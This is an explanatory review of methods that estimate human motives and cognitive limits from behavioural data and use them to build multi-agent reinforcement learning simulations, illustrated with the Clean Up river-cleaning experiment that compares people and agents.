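# Fitting simulated agents with human limits to behavioural data, and testing what they predict

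## The proposal and the steps of the loop

Economists, psychologists and ecologists often study groups by simulation. They write a program full of artificial people, called agents, and watch whether the agents empty a fishing ground, jam a road or settle on a price. The modeller has to specify what each agent wants and how well it can pursue it, and for a long time modellers mostly assumed both. A newer proposal is to estimate them from records of real people's choices. Agents with those wants and limits then learn alongside one another in a simulated world, and the modeller compares their behaviour with that of people in a task that wasn't used in the estimation. Where the agents behave differently from people, the modeller revises them and repeats the loop.

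The learning step comes from multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, where each one's actions affect what the others experience. The estimation step draws on older work in psychology and economics, where researchers have studied bounded rationality (making the best choices one can with limited perception, memory, time or ability to calculate) since Herbert Simon's work in the 1950s.

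### What matrix games leave out

Laboratory studies of cooperation usually use matrix games, in which two people each pick one of two actions and a table gives each person's payoff for every combination. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) gives a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which both players get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0.

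Game theory's standard prediction for such a table is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by switching alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, the equilibrium is for both players to defect, yet many people cooperate. People reach an equilibrium reliably only if they correctly predict what the other player will do and then choose the best reply. Zhu and colleagues (2024) note in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* that people often fail at both. Their data, over 90,000 decisions in 2,416 computer-generated games, also contained departures from equilibrium.

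Making the player more human would not fix the matrix game, though, because the matrix itself leaves out too much. Real dilemmas unfold over time. Cooperation describes a whole course of behaviour and comes in degrees, and people can usually see a little of what the other is starting to do before they commit themselves. They also know only part of their situation. Leibo and colleagues list these omissions and show, with two small video games, that they can reverse a prediction. In Gathering, two players collect apples and can zap each other out of play for a while. In Wolfpack, two wolves hunt a prey animal, and both earn a reward if both are close by at the capture. The same experimental change can encourage cooperation in one game and discourage it in the other, even though each game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma when reduced to a table of average payoffs for cooperative and uncooperative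 play. Anyone working from the tables would expect much the same behaviour in both games.

Much of the evidence on cooperation comes from matrix games because they are cheap to run, are easy to repeat in any country and can be solved exactly.

### One environment for people and agents

Hertz, Köster and colleagues (2025) set out the alternative in *Beyond the Matrix*, a review in *Cognition*. Their models consist of a simulated environment and its inhabitants, which a researcher can alter separately. The inhabitants can be people at a screen or learning agents. Because both act in much the same environment, the agents' behaviour serves as a prediction about people. If people behave differently from the agents, the researcher has reason to change the agents' rewards, attention or working memory.

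The richer world does not by itself give agents realistic motives. Hertz and colleagues state that fully self-interested agents fail to cooperate in social dilemmas under both MARL and game theory, and that both approaches need an added social preference to match human data. In most of the work they review, researchers add this preference by hand and look for a qualitative match between agents and people. The loop also requires numerical estimates of the motives and the limits, taken from data.

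The mathematical frame for all this is the Markov game, a model of several players whose joint actions change a shared state and yield each player a reward. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, give the version in which players see only part of the state:

- At each step the world is in some state s, and player i receives a partial observation o_i of it.
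- Each player takes an action a_i. The joint action and the current state together fix the probabilities of the next state.
- Each player then receives a reward r_i, which depends on the old state, everyone's actions and the new state.

A policy π_i gives the probability of each action for each observation. A player's value is the reward it can expect over time under everyone's policies, V_i = E[Σ γ^t r_i(t)], where the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Hughes and colleagues set γ at 0.99, so a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one. A matrix game is the special case with a single state that everybody can see.

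The modeller writes a reward function, which assigns numbers to physical events such as eating an apple, and the agent tries to maximise these numbers. The modeller does not specify in the program which behaviour is cooperative. In a model of people, the reward function may also include an intrinsic reward, which represents an inner motive such as caring about reputation, in addition to the task's own rewards.

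Most of this work uses independent learning. Each agent has its own neural network and its own experience, adjusts its policy to raise its own value, and treats the other agents as part of the environment.

### Once round the loop

1. Researchers record what people did in some task, along with what they could see at the time and what was at stake. They keep part of the record aside as held-out data, for testing only.
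2. They search for the reward function and the limits under which the recorded choices are most probable. Inferring a reward function from behaviour in this way is inverse reinforcement learning.
3. They put agents with those rewards and limits into a simulated environment and train them together until their behaviour settles, if it does.
4. They do the same in an unseen task, one whose rules, payoffs or environment differ from those that produced the fitting data, and write down what the agents do. The motives and limits carry over from the first task. The policies generally do not, since agents have to learn afresh what works.
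5. People play the new task.
6. The researchers compare, and change whatever part of the agents looks responsible for the mismatch. Once they have done so, the data from step 5 have become fitting data, and the revised agents need a fresh test.

Hertz and colleagues say some studies have already closed the loop, in the looser sense of testing whether people show a pattern that agents had produced. Their example is Clean Up, a game in which players share an orchard and a polluted river. Others have proposed a similar cycle that uses language models in place of people. *General Social Agents* (2025) suggests automating the whole sequence of theory, prediction and test. It warns that prompts tuned on one dataset tend to overfit it unless researchers validate them on distinct but related data. The warning applies equally to step 2.

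### A small worked case

Step 2 needs a rule connecting what people want to what they do, and it has to allow for inconsistency, since the same person facing the same choice twice may choose differently. The common one is the softmax rule. For two options it reads

P = 1/(1 + exp(−βΔu)),

where P is the probability of choosing the first option, Δu is how much better that option is in the chooser's own terms, and β is precision, or how reliably the chooser picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss. As β grows, even a small advantage settles the matter.

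Suppose helping costs the helper 1 and gives a partner 3, and the helper values the partner's gain at weight α. Then Δu = 3α − 1. A purely selfish and perfectly precise player has α = 0 and never helps. If 62 per cent of people in an experiment help, βΔu must equal ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.49, for the softmax rule to return 0.62. If the modeller assumes β = 1, then 3α − 1 ≈ 0.49 and α is about 0.5, which means that people care about a stranger's gain half as much as their own.

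If the gift shrinks to 2 and the cost stays the same, Δu becomes 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0, and the model predicts that 50 per cent will help. A short laboratory experiment could prove this prediction wrong. However, the prediction depends on assuming β = 1, which nobody measured, and other pairs of α and β reproduce the 62 per cent equally well.

### Why the agents have to train together

The example needed no training because the partner did nothing. In a version where two people decide at the same moment, each can pay 1 to help, and each receives 3 only if both pay. Helping is now worth q(3 + 3α) − 1, where q is the chance that the other person helps. With α = 0.5 this is 4.5q − 1. A player who expects a 20 per cent chance of help will help about 48 per cent of the time, and one who expects 90 per cent will help about 95 per cent of the time. So the fitted α and β are no longer enough to predict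 a player's choice. The prediction also depends on q, which comes from the other player's solution to the same problem.

In a game this small, one can solve for the self-consistent rate, which is about 97 per cent. With five players walking around a map for a thousand steps, no one could write down an equation and solve it, so the modeller trains the agents instead. The agents play, each adjusts to what the others currently do, and the modeller sees what behaviour they end up with.

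The agents' eventual behaviour is hard to predict from their motives alone. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) points out that learning processes that influence one another can produce cooperation, collusion or consensus. But because all the agents adapt at once, each one learns in an environment that keeps changing, and *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) reports that independent learners often become greedy and defect against one another unless someone changes the rewards.

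*Collective cooperative intelligence* (Barfuss, Flack and colleagues, 2025), a perspective article in *PNAS*, gives the clearest illustration. Two agents repeatedly choose whether to contribute to a public good, in a world that is either prosperous or degraded. Each agent that defects, by not contributing, adds 10 percentage points to the chance that a prosperous world collapses into a degraded one. After a collapse, both agents lose 5 at every step until the world recovers, which has a 1 per cent chance of happening at each step. What the agents learn depends on their discount factor, which measures how much they care about the future. Below 0.7 they always end in full defection, and above 0.85 they always end in full cooperation. Between those values, either outcome can last, and which one they reach depends on their starting point.

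This makes it hard to predict group behaviour from fitted parameters. Two groups with identical motives and limits can do opposite things because they began differently or have different histories. When the discount factor rises slowly in the simulation, defectors switch to cooperating at about 0.83, but when it falls again they keep cooperating down to 0.7. The length of training also matters. Two learning paths that started from almost the same point seemed to have settled after about 180 steps and stayed put for over 200 more, but then moved to very different strategies, so a modeller who stopped training at step 300 would have reported the wrong result.

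Barfuss and colleagues argue more broadly that complex systems science and MARL have opposite strengths. Complex systems science, the study of how group-level patterns arise from many interacting parts, has good tools for finding tipping points like these, but the individuals in its models are usually very simple. MARL can represent learning, memory and motive in a changing environment, but its simulations need a lot of computation, are highly random and have many free parameters, which makes the results hard to interpret. They note that many older agent-based models were criticised as "garbage in, garbage out" because they had too many free parameters and too little evidence behind their rules. Letting agents learn removes some of the hand-written rules but not the free parameters.

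This is first of all a practical problem for the loop, because every candidate pair of α and β may need its own training run, and several runs if chance affects the outcome. Ten values of each, with five runs per pair, makes 500 runs, and Leibo and colleagues trained their Gathering agents for 40 million steps at a time. Barfuss and colleagues favour replacing the noisy simulation with deterministic equations for the average course of learning, in environments with only a few states. This makes the behaviour easy to map but loses much of the richness that was the reason for leaving matrix games, so it probably works best as a check on larger simulations.

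### Limits built in and limits learned

An agent in one of these models can fall short of perfect play for two quite different reasons.

The modeller builds in some limits. The agent may see only part of the map (in Gathering, 15 squares ahead and 10 from side to side), its memory may be limited, or its choices may be noisy, as with a low β. Such limits can change how a whole group behaves. In *Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents* (Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues, 2021), six agents paired up to row boats across a river. Each agent had a colour, which was easy to see but only loosely related to how well it rowed, and a small badge that identified it. Agents whose networks could carry information from one moment to the next relied less on colour when choosing partners than agents without that memory, though all of them still discriminated substantially.

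Other limits arise because agents have to learn. Nobody tells them the rules, so they act on whatever experience has taught them. Hertz and colleagues describe a game in which groups settle on one variety of berry to plant, more often a brightly coloured one. Nobody programmed this preference into the agents. They learn about bright berries faster because bright pixels are larger numbers, which produce larger adjustments to the network. Independent learning adds another limit, since an agent that treats others as part of the environment never reasons about what they are learning. Leibo and colleagues call this "a particular kind of bounded rationality".

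The difference matters for fitting because researchers can estimate a memory span or a β directly, and may be able to check it against a separate memory test. The limits that come from learning depend on the learning rate, the size of the network and the length of training, and it is much less obvious what those correspond to in a person. Hertz and colleagues concede that deep reinforcement learning agents start from random networks and improve gradually, while people arrive with a lifetime of experience and can pick up a new game in minutes. An agent that plays badly because it has not yet learned to walk round a wall is a poor model of a person who plays badly because she lost track of the score, even if their results agree.

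### Why not simply copy what people do

Behavioural cloning is an easier way to build a simulated person. It trains a network to copy the actions people took, without a theory of their motives or a choice rule, and it often fits the data very well.

The classic argument against relying on it comes from macroeconomics. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Robert Lucas (1976) criticised the large statistical models that governments used to compare policies. Those models contained fitted regularities, such as how spending follows income. Lucas accepted that the models forecast well over the short run, but he argued that the regularities result from people making sensible decisions under the existing rules, so if the rules change, the decisions and the regularities change too.

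One of Lucas's examples is a consumer who spends in proportion to the steady income she expects to have. An economist who watches her for years will find an equation that predicts her spending well from a weighted average of her past incomes. If the government then announces a permanent supplement, she raises her spending at once, but the equation forecasts a slow climb because it contains only past incomes. The forecast eventually catches up in this case, but Lucas showed that the error never goes away if the supplement grows every year.

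In Lucas's tax example, existing estimates of how firms respond to an investment tax credit treated every credit as permanent, but firms that know a credit is temporary will hurry to invest while it lasts. For a credit that is typically off for five years and on for one, he calculated that switching it on would have about 4.5 times the estimated effect, though he expected a more realistic treatment of delays to lower this figure somewhat.

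A clone has the same problem as the spending equation. If it is trained only on the first helping experiment, it learns that 62 per cent of people help, and its training data give no basis for predicting a different figure when the gift shrinks to 2. The model with α and β predicts 50 per cent because it includes the payoff explicitly. Lucas's distinction also shows why testing on held-out data from the same task is not enough. Predicting those data well is like forecasting the next quarter, and he held that success at this is no evidence about what happens under new rules.

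Economic modellers have tried to answer the Lucas critique, and some have claimed success too quickly. *The AI Economist* (2021), which trains simulated workers together with a simulated tax planner, states that its approach does not suffer from the critique because its workers adapt to policy. *ADAGE* (Evans, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) is more careful. It notes that most learned agents still need retraining when conditions change, and it trains agents that take the current rules as an input, so that their behaviour can change when a tax rate does. But Lucas also required agents to have the motives of real people, since agents with the wrong motives will adapt to a new tax in the wrong way. Neither approach guarantees realistic motives, which the estimation step is meant to provide.

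The argument assumes stable motives and limits rather than stable behaviour, and it still needs evidence that α and β stay the same when the task changes. Copying also has some promise. Hertz and colleagues cite work in which researchers used clones to design harder versions of psychological tasks, and people did find these versions harder. A clone trained over many different payoffs might handle the smaller gift well.

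Lucas also argued that outsiders can predict how people will respond to a new rule only if there is reason to think that people understand the rule in the same way the outsiders do. Someone an hour into an unfamiliar game may not yet understand its rules that way. In that case, the prediction depends on how quickly people learn, which is one of the things current MARL agents imitate least well.

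## Estimating one person's rewards and mental limits together

The helping example had two unknowns and only one observed percentage, so the modeller had to assume a value for β. Studies of people acting alone have made more progress. They use richer records of behaviour and describe a person's limits in more detail than a single β can, with quantities such as the time an eye needs to take in a word or the number of moves a player looks ahead.

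Researchers can judge these methods with two checks. In a parameter recovery check, they simulate an agent with known settings, fit the model to its behaviour and see whether the fit recovers those settings. This needs no human participants, and if a method fails, researchers have little reason to trust its estimates for people. The other check is whether the fitted model predicts behaviour in a different task, as the loop requires.

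### Searching a menu

Kangasrääsiö, Athukorala and colleagues (2016), in *Inferring Cognitive Models from Data using Approximate Bayesian Computation*, fitted a model of how people search a drop-down menu for an item. Their data came from an earlier experiment in which 21 participants saw a label and then looked for the matching item among eight as quickly as they could. The item was missing from the menu in about a tenth of the trials.

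The model is based on computational rationality, the assumption that people behave in whatever way best serves their goals, given the limits of their eyes, memory and so on. The modeller specifies the goals and limits, then uses reinforcement learning to find the behaviour. The simulated user can look at any of the eight items, click the one it is looking at, or report that the item it is searching for is missing. It receives a large reward for a correct answer, a large penalty for a wrong one, and a penalty for each look equal to the time the look takes. Over 20 million practice trials, it learns a search strategy suited to its limits.

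Fitting means running this backwards, from behaviour to limits. Statisticians would normally write down a likelihood, a formula for the probability of the data under each set of parameter values. No usable formula exists here, because the researchers wanted to fit the model to click times alone, and many different sequences of looks can produce the same click time. Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) replaces the formula with simulation:

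1. State which parameter values are plausible before seeing the data. For the duration of a look, Kangasrääsiö and colleagues used a bell curve centred on 300 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 100.
2. Pick a candidate value, train an agent with it and simulate the agent's click times.
3. Measure how far the simulated times are from the human ones. The formula was d = a(m_obs − m_sim)² + b|s_obs − s_sim|, where m is the mean time, s is the standard deviation, and a and b set the scale.
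4. Repeat with other candidates.
5. Keep the values that give a small d, weighted by how plausible they were at the start. The result is a range of likely values with a peak, which serves as the best single estimate.

The simplest version tries candidates densely across the whole range. Since each candidate took about six hours, the researchers used a faster variant, which fits a smooth curve through the discrepancies found so far and estimates the curve's uncertainty. It usually picks the next candidate where the curve is low or uncertain. Estimating one parameter took 100 candidates, and four took 600.

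Earlier modellers had set the duration of each look to 400 milliseconds, a value from the literature. With that value the model predicted an average search time of 1.49 seconds, but people took 0.92. With ABC's estimate of 244 milliseconds, it predicted 0.93 seconds. This close agreement was misleading because the average mixed trials with and without the item. The fitted model took several times too long to decide that an item was missing, whereas people gave up on missing items faster than they found ones that were present.

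Kangasrääsiö and colleagues then compared the two kinds of trial separately and added features to the model one at a time.

| Model | Look duration (ms) | Chance of recalling the whole menu | Chance of reading a neighbouring item | Time, item missing (ms) | Time, item present (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 210 | – | – | 1,500 | 770 |
| + delay for clicking | 170 | – | – | 1,300 | 1,000 |
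| + memory for the menu | 290 | 87% | – | 570 | 980 |
| + side vision | 280 | 69% | 93% | 640 | 1,000 |
| People | – | – | – | 490 | 970 |

The estimate of each limit depends on which others the model includes. Adding memory to the agent raises the estimated look duration from 170 to 290 milliseconds, and adding side vision lowers the estimated recall probability by 18 percentage points. Someone who wanted to use the human recall probability in another task would therefore have to choose between two quite different estimates.

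Still, the added features improved the model's prediction of how many items people look at, which the fitting did not use. The original model looked at 6.0 items on average before declaring one missing, and the final model looked at 2.0, close to the human figure of 1.9. However, the researchers had seen the eye-movement records before deciding which features to add, so this is weaker evidence than a fresh experiment would give.

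They also fitted five participants individually. Recall ranged from 54 to 76 per cent, and most participants' own models matched them better than the group model did. But they tested each individual model on the trials they had fitted it to, which gives it an advantage over the group model. Training the agent again with the same settings also sometimes produced a different search strategy, probably because several strategies were almost equally good.

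### Acting sensibly on a wrong picture of the world

The simulated menu user has a correct model of its task but is slow or forgetful. People also make mistakes because they misunderstand the situation. Inverse rational control estimates these misunderstandings. It assumes that a person acts optimally given their own, possibly mistaken, model of the world, and it infers that model together with the person's rewards and costs.

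*Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) tried this joint estimation on a simulated animal foraging at two boxes. Food appears and vanishes at random in each box, and a colour on the box hints at whether any is there. Getting food adds 1 to the animal's reward, opening a box subtracts 0.3, and each move between locations subtracts 0.2. Since the animal can't see into a closed box, it acts on a belief, a running estimate of the probability that food is inside.

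That belief depends on what the animal assumes about the box. In one box, food appeared with a 15 per cent chance per step and vanished with a 5 per cent chance, but the simulated animal assumed 20 and 10 per cent. Suppose there were no colours, and the animal opened the box as soon as its belief passed 30 per cent, the point at which the expected food outweighs the effort. After emptying the box, it would put the chance of new food at 20 per cent after one step and 34 per cent after two, so it would open the box at the second step. The true chance would then be only 27 per cent. An observer who assumed that the animal knew the true rates would conclude that the effort of opening a box is equivalent to less than 0.27 of the food's value, and so would underestimate the animal's dislike of effort.

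Wu and colleagues estimate the animal's beliefs and costs by alternating between two steps. Starting from a guess at its assumptions and costs, they infer what the animal probably believed at each moment. They then adjust the assumptions and costs to make the recorded actions more probable given those beliefs, and repeat both steps until the fit stops improving.

Wu and colleagues tested whether their method could recover known parameters from 5,000 time steps of one simulated animal's behaviour. The estimates were close to the true values, and an agent built from them behaved almost identically to the original. The error in the estimated penalty for opening a box partly offset the errors in the estimated rates at which food appears and disappears. Wu and colleagues expect more data to shrink such errors. With this much data, two different sets of parameter values can predict nearly the same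 behaviour in this task, but they might well predict different behaviour in a task where opening a box carries no penalty.

*Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Schrater and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to continuous movement. The simulated subject steers towards a "firefly", a target that flashes briefly and disappears, and has to judge its own position from the apparent motion of the ground. The experimenter could see everything the animal sensed in Wu and colleagues' version, but in this one the noise in the subject's senses is hidden from the experimenter. The fitting procedure therefore has to average over many versions of what the subject might have perceived.

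The extension also makes fitting require much less computation. Kwon and colleagues train one agent across the full range of possible settings, with the settings as an extra input, so that it can act according to any of them. They can then test new candidate settings by changing the input, without further training. The method closely recovered the true settings from 500 simulated trials. Chen (2022), in *Rationalizing How Monkeys Catch Fireflies*, then applied inverse rational control to monkeys steering with a joystick, whose true settings are unknown.

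### Limits measured in steps of reasoning

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, model how long a person thinks before acting. They do this because the softmax rule makes mistakes depend on how much worse the other option is and ignores how hard that is to find out. In their example, someone in a maze prefers an orange star to a blue one and heads for it when the route is easy to find. When the route takes more searching to find, the same person settles for the blue star. The softmax rule can't explain the change, because the stars and the distances to them are the same in both cases.

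A latent inference budget is the number of steps for which a person runs some reasoning procedure before acting. It is latent because nobody observes it. With k for the budget, the probability of action a in situation s is

P(a | s) = Σ_k p(k) · P(a | s, R, k),

where R is the reward function and p(k) is how often this person, or this group of people, uses budget k. Fitting means finding the R and p(k) that make the recorded actions most probable. The sum looks expensive, but many reasoning procedures can stop at any point and still give an answer. For these, a single run of twenty steps produces the answers for all the shorter budgets on the way.

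The recovery check used five simulated agents with budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps, in mazes with five exits of unknown value. The method recovered the budgets almost perfectly. In positions not used for fitting, it predicted the agents' next move 44 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a softmax model. Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining mistakes to errors in the estimated rewards, so the check is stronger evidence for the estimated limits than for the estimated rewards. The check was also fairly easy, because the fitted model and the simulated agents used the same reasoning procedure.

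Their first human data came from a reference game, in which a speaker sees three colours and describes one for a listener to pick out. A literal speaker just names the colour. A speaker who thinks a step further imagines how the listener will interpret the word, and if two of the colours could pass for purple, may call the bluer one "blue". The budget is the number of these steps the speaker takes. The dataset has 46,994 rounds from 948 games.

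The budgets barely changed accuracy. A purely literal model identified the speaker's target from the description 83.3 per cent of the time. Separate budgets for pairs of different skill gave 84.0 per cent, against 83.9 for a softmax model fitted to the same groups. Separate budgets for easy, medium and hard rounds gave 82.7 per cent, lower than both the softmax model (83.5) and the literal one. The estimated budgets look sensible, since the least successful pairs are estimated to be entirely literal speakers and the more successful ones a mixture. Non-literal speakers appear only in the hardest rounds, but this result comes from the least accurate version of the model.

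For chess, Jacob and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search as the reasoning procedure. It explores possible continuations of the game one after another, and the budget was the number it explores. They first trained a network to judge positions, using about 6 million human moves, and then estimated budgets from a smaller set of about 75,000, so they estimated only the limits, with the values already fixed. A network that copied human moves without searching predicted 42.06 per cent of moves, and a search with a fixed budget of 100 predicted 43.64 per cent. Varying the budget with the player's rating raised this to 44.17 per cent, compared with 43.77 per cent for an established rival model that varies how the search explores.

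These gains are small, and the pattern in the budgets is better evidence for the method. The budgets, estimated from the moves alone, rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed. The link with time is the most persuasive because the rules set the time limit, and people with more time can be expected to think for longer.

### Foresight that changes from moment to moment

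The same person may plan well ahead on an empty road and only a step or two ahead as a car approaches. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) estimates each participant's reward function together with a depth of foresight that varies with the situation. The data come from 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people driving on a simulated highway.

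Kim and colleagues fit each participant's data in two stages. First, they train four agents that share one reward function. A separate network learns to tell the participant's actions from the agents', while the agents learn to make this harder, and this training produces the shared reward function. The agents differ in how many steps of reward their training adds up directly before it relies on a learned estimate of the rest. These depths were 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps in the crossing task and ranged from 2.4 to 4.8 seconds in the driving task. In the second stage, the agents stay fixed and another network learns how to weight them in each situation so that the mixture best predicts the participant's actions.

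| Share of actions predicted correctly | Crossing | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning with unlimited foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One limited depth for everyone | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Four depths, weights fixed within an episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Four depths, weights varying with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Behavioural cloning | 68.9% | 79.4% |

These figures come from road layouts and traffic scenarios that the researchers kept out of the fitting. In crossing, a single limited depth gives most of the improvement over unlimited foresight. Mixing four depths with fixed weights adds only 0.7 points in crossing and 2.1 in driving, and letting the mixture change with the situation adds another three or four. Cloning still predicts single actions best, but the varying mixture does slightly better when the agents play whole episodes by themselves. Its success rates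 at crossing differed from participants' by 17.8 percentage points on average, compared with 19.0 for the clones. In driving, the rate of overtaking every car differed from participants' by 11.9 points for the mixture and 14.1 for the clones.

Near vehicles, estimated foresight became shorter in the crossing task and longer in the driving task. Kim and colleagues tested whether these shifts were related to personality. More impulsive drivers showed a larger shift after adjusting for task score (a correlation of 0.42). The relationship was in the same direction in the crossing task, but weak enough that it could be due to chance. The driving result is also uncertain, because when the researchers retrained the model from a different random start, the new ranking of drivers by shift correlated only about 0.2 with the old one.

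The foresight of more anxious participants varied less from situation to situation, with a correlation of −0.30, but the recovery check gives good reason to doubt this result. Kim and colleagues simulated participants whose foresight did not depend on the situation. When they fitted the model to these simulated participants, they still found about half the usual amount of variation, and that variation had a correlation of −0.24 with anxiety. So the link with anxiety could arise simply because people differ in their typical mix of depths. The size of the shift near vehicles was recovered more accurately, with a rank correlation between true and recovered values of 0.90 for crossing and 0.77 for driving. However, Kim and colleagues checked only the second stage, treating the four agents and their reward as known.

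The model may also not measure foresight. None of the four agents looks ahead when it acts. The number of steps affects how each one was trained, and someone who becomes more erratic near cars could produce a similar shift. Kim and colleagues call their measure a proxy and suggest testing it by putting people under time pressure. They also don't treat the estimated reward as what a participant truly wants, because earlier theoretical work had shown that different combinations of reward and planning can produce the same behaviour.

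### How far the estimates have been checked

| Method | Taken as given | Estimated from behaviour | Known values recovered from simulated agents? | Different task predicted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC for menu search | Goals, and a correct understanding of the task | Look duration, clicking delay, memory, side vision | No check reported | No |
| Inverse rational control | Best choices under the person's own model of the world | That model, and rewards and costs | Yes, with small offsetting errors | No |
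| Latent inference budgets | The reasoning procedure | Budgets, and in the maze also rewards | Budgets yes, rewards less well | No |
| Situation-dependent foresight | One reward function per person, four possible depths | The reward, and the weight on each depth | In part, for the weights only | No, only new layouts and traffic |

All four methods have a "no" in the last column, which matters most for the loop. *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) comes closer. It estimated rewards and discount factors from people moving through virtual reality. It reports accurate predictions across people and tasks, and an agent that reproduces human paths in new environments. A discount factor represents limited planning only crudely, and every task involved navigation, but the estimates were tested in conditions beyond one fixed game.

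### When the other players are modelled too

In group tasks such as the two-person helping game, unlike in menu search, people's choices also depend on what they expect from the other players. Any estimate of one player's rewards and limits therefore rests on assumptions about the others. In the reference game, for example, a speaker who says "purple" when two colours could be purple may have considered only the word's literal meaning, or may be counting on a clever partner to work out which one is meant. To tell which, the modeller also needs to estimate what the speaker expects from the listener.

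One way around this is to treat the other players' recorded actions as part of the environment and fit each person separately. This can work for estimation, but a new task has no recorded actions, so the agents still have to train together to predict behaviour in it.

The alternative is to fit all the players jointly. ABC allows this in principle, since it only requires a simulation that can be run repeatedly. But the menu study used 600 candidates to fit four parameters, and five different players with four parameters each would have twenty. Training one agent for all settings, as Kwon and colleagues did, would reduce the computation, though each agent would then need to adapt to every combination of the other players' settings as well as its own. Identical groups can also settle into opposite patterns, so a simulation can fail to match the data even when its settings are right.

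In the chess results, estimated budgets rose with the opponent's rating. This may partly reflect the players' own ability, since strong players often meet strong opponents, but Jacob and colleagues also expect people to plan for longer against a stronger opponent. If they do, a modeller can't assume that a budget measured in one game will apply against a different opponent. The model would also need a rule, estimated from data, for how much effort people put into thinking about each opponent.

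## A river-cleaning game played by people and by learning agents

In Clean Up, a simple video game, five players repeatedly choose between picking apples for themselves and cleaning a river that everybody's apples depend on. Researchers had already trained many kinds of agent in the game when McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, asked people to play it too. Hughes and colleagues (2025) present a revised version of the study. The researchers chose the agents' motives by hand, without the estimation step used in the single-person studies, and then compared the agents with people playing nearly the same game.

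### Why nobody wants to clean

The map has an orchard on one side and a river on the other. An apple is worth one point to whoever picks it. Pollution keeps building up in the river, and apples grow back more slowly as it does. The chance that an apple regrows at a given step is

p × (D − F)/(D − A),

where F is the polluted share of the river, D is the share at which growth stops and A is the share below which apples grow at the full rate p. Players can clean the river with a tool, but cleaning earns nothing, and a player at the river can't pick apples. Players can also fine one another, at some cost to themselves.

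To check that this is a real dilemma for people, Hughes and colleagues divided the human players in each round into those who cleaned for at least 76 steps and those who cleaned less, and compared the average number of apples each group collected.

| | Player cleans | Player doesn't clean |
|---|---|---|
| All four others clean | 372 | 466 |
| None of the others clean | 150 | 110 |

A player surrounded by cleaners does best by staying in the orchard, but if all five do so they get 110 apples each when they could have had 372. The bottom row differs from a Prisoner's Dilemma because a lone cleaner collected more than players did in groups where nobody cleaned. The four numbers are ordered as in Chicken, where each player wants the other to give way but both do worst if neither does. So even selfish players have some reason to clean, and a group that cleans a little isn't necessarily showing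 concern for others.

### Agents that dislike falling behind

Each agent learns independently, using a network that receives the pixels around the agent and outputs a policy and an estimate of the reward still to come. In actor-critic learning, the agent compares what happened after an action with this estimate. If things went better than estimated, the action becomes more likely in similar situations, and the estimate also moves towards what happened.

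Purely selfish agents of this kind usually fail to keep the river clean. Hughes and colleagues therefore added an intrinsic reward for reputation:

reputation reward = −w₁ · max(c̄ − c, 0) − w₂ · max(c − c̄, 0).

Here c is how much the agent has cleaned recently and c̄ is the group's average. The first term penalises cleaning less than the average, and the second penalises cleaning more. Each agent has its own weights, with w₁ between 2.4 and 3.0 and w₂ between 0.16 and 0.20, so the penalty for falling below the average is about 15 times the penalty for exceeding it by the same amount. The score c fades by 3 per cent at every step, so an act of cleaning loses half its weight after about 23 steps.

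Hughes and colleagues connect this reward with competitive altruism, the theory that people try to look more generous than their peers because generosity requires sacrifice and so signals good qualities. The formula is a slightly odd match for the theory, because an agent does best by cleaning exactly the average amount, not more. It also sets no target for the group, so if nobody cleans, everyone is at the average and nobody receives a penalty. Hughes and colleagues accept that almost all of the agents' reward comes from apples by the end of training, and they describe the reputation reward as a nudge that helps the group discover cleaning while it learns.

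The agents also need to know that cleaning earns a good reputation. The researchers supply this too, by giving each agent a running measure of its own and the others' cleaning.

### The experiment with people

The participants were 120 people from University College London's psychology pool, with an average age of 21.5. After six tutorials, they played in groups of five for 14 rounds of about two minutes each. They received £15 plus half a penny per point and earned about £31 on average.

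In the seven identifiable rounds, every player had a different colour, and bars on the screen showed how much each of the five had cleaned recently. In the seven anonymous rounds, the other four players looked alike, and each player saw only their own bar. Half the groups started with the identifiable rounds and half with the anonymous ones.

The researchers trained one population of 120 agents in each condition and divided it into 24 groups of five for testing. They imitated anonymity by adding heavy noise to the information about who had cleaned.

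| Average per group and round | People, identifiable | People, anonymous | Agents, identifiable | Agents, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 1,227 | 982 | 604 | 339 |
| Steps spent cleaning | 396 | 337 | 422 | 299 |
| Turn-taking (0 to 1) | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Territoriality (0 to 1) | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

All four measures move in the same direction for people and agents. The human differences are also very unlikely to be chance: for cleaning, F(1, 310) = 199.4, and for points, F(1, 310) = 89.4, both with p < 0.0001. (F compares the difference between conditions with the variation left unexplained.)

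The sizes of the effects agree less well. Identifiability raised points by 25 per cent in people and 78 per cent in agents, and cleaning by 18 per cent in people and 41 per cent in agents. The similar totals for cleaning are a coincidence, because people's rounds lasted 2,000 steps and the agents' only 1,000, so the agents cleaned roughly twice as much per step.

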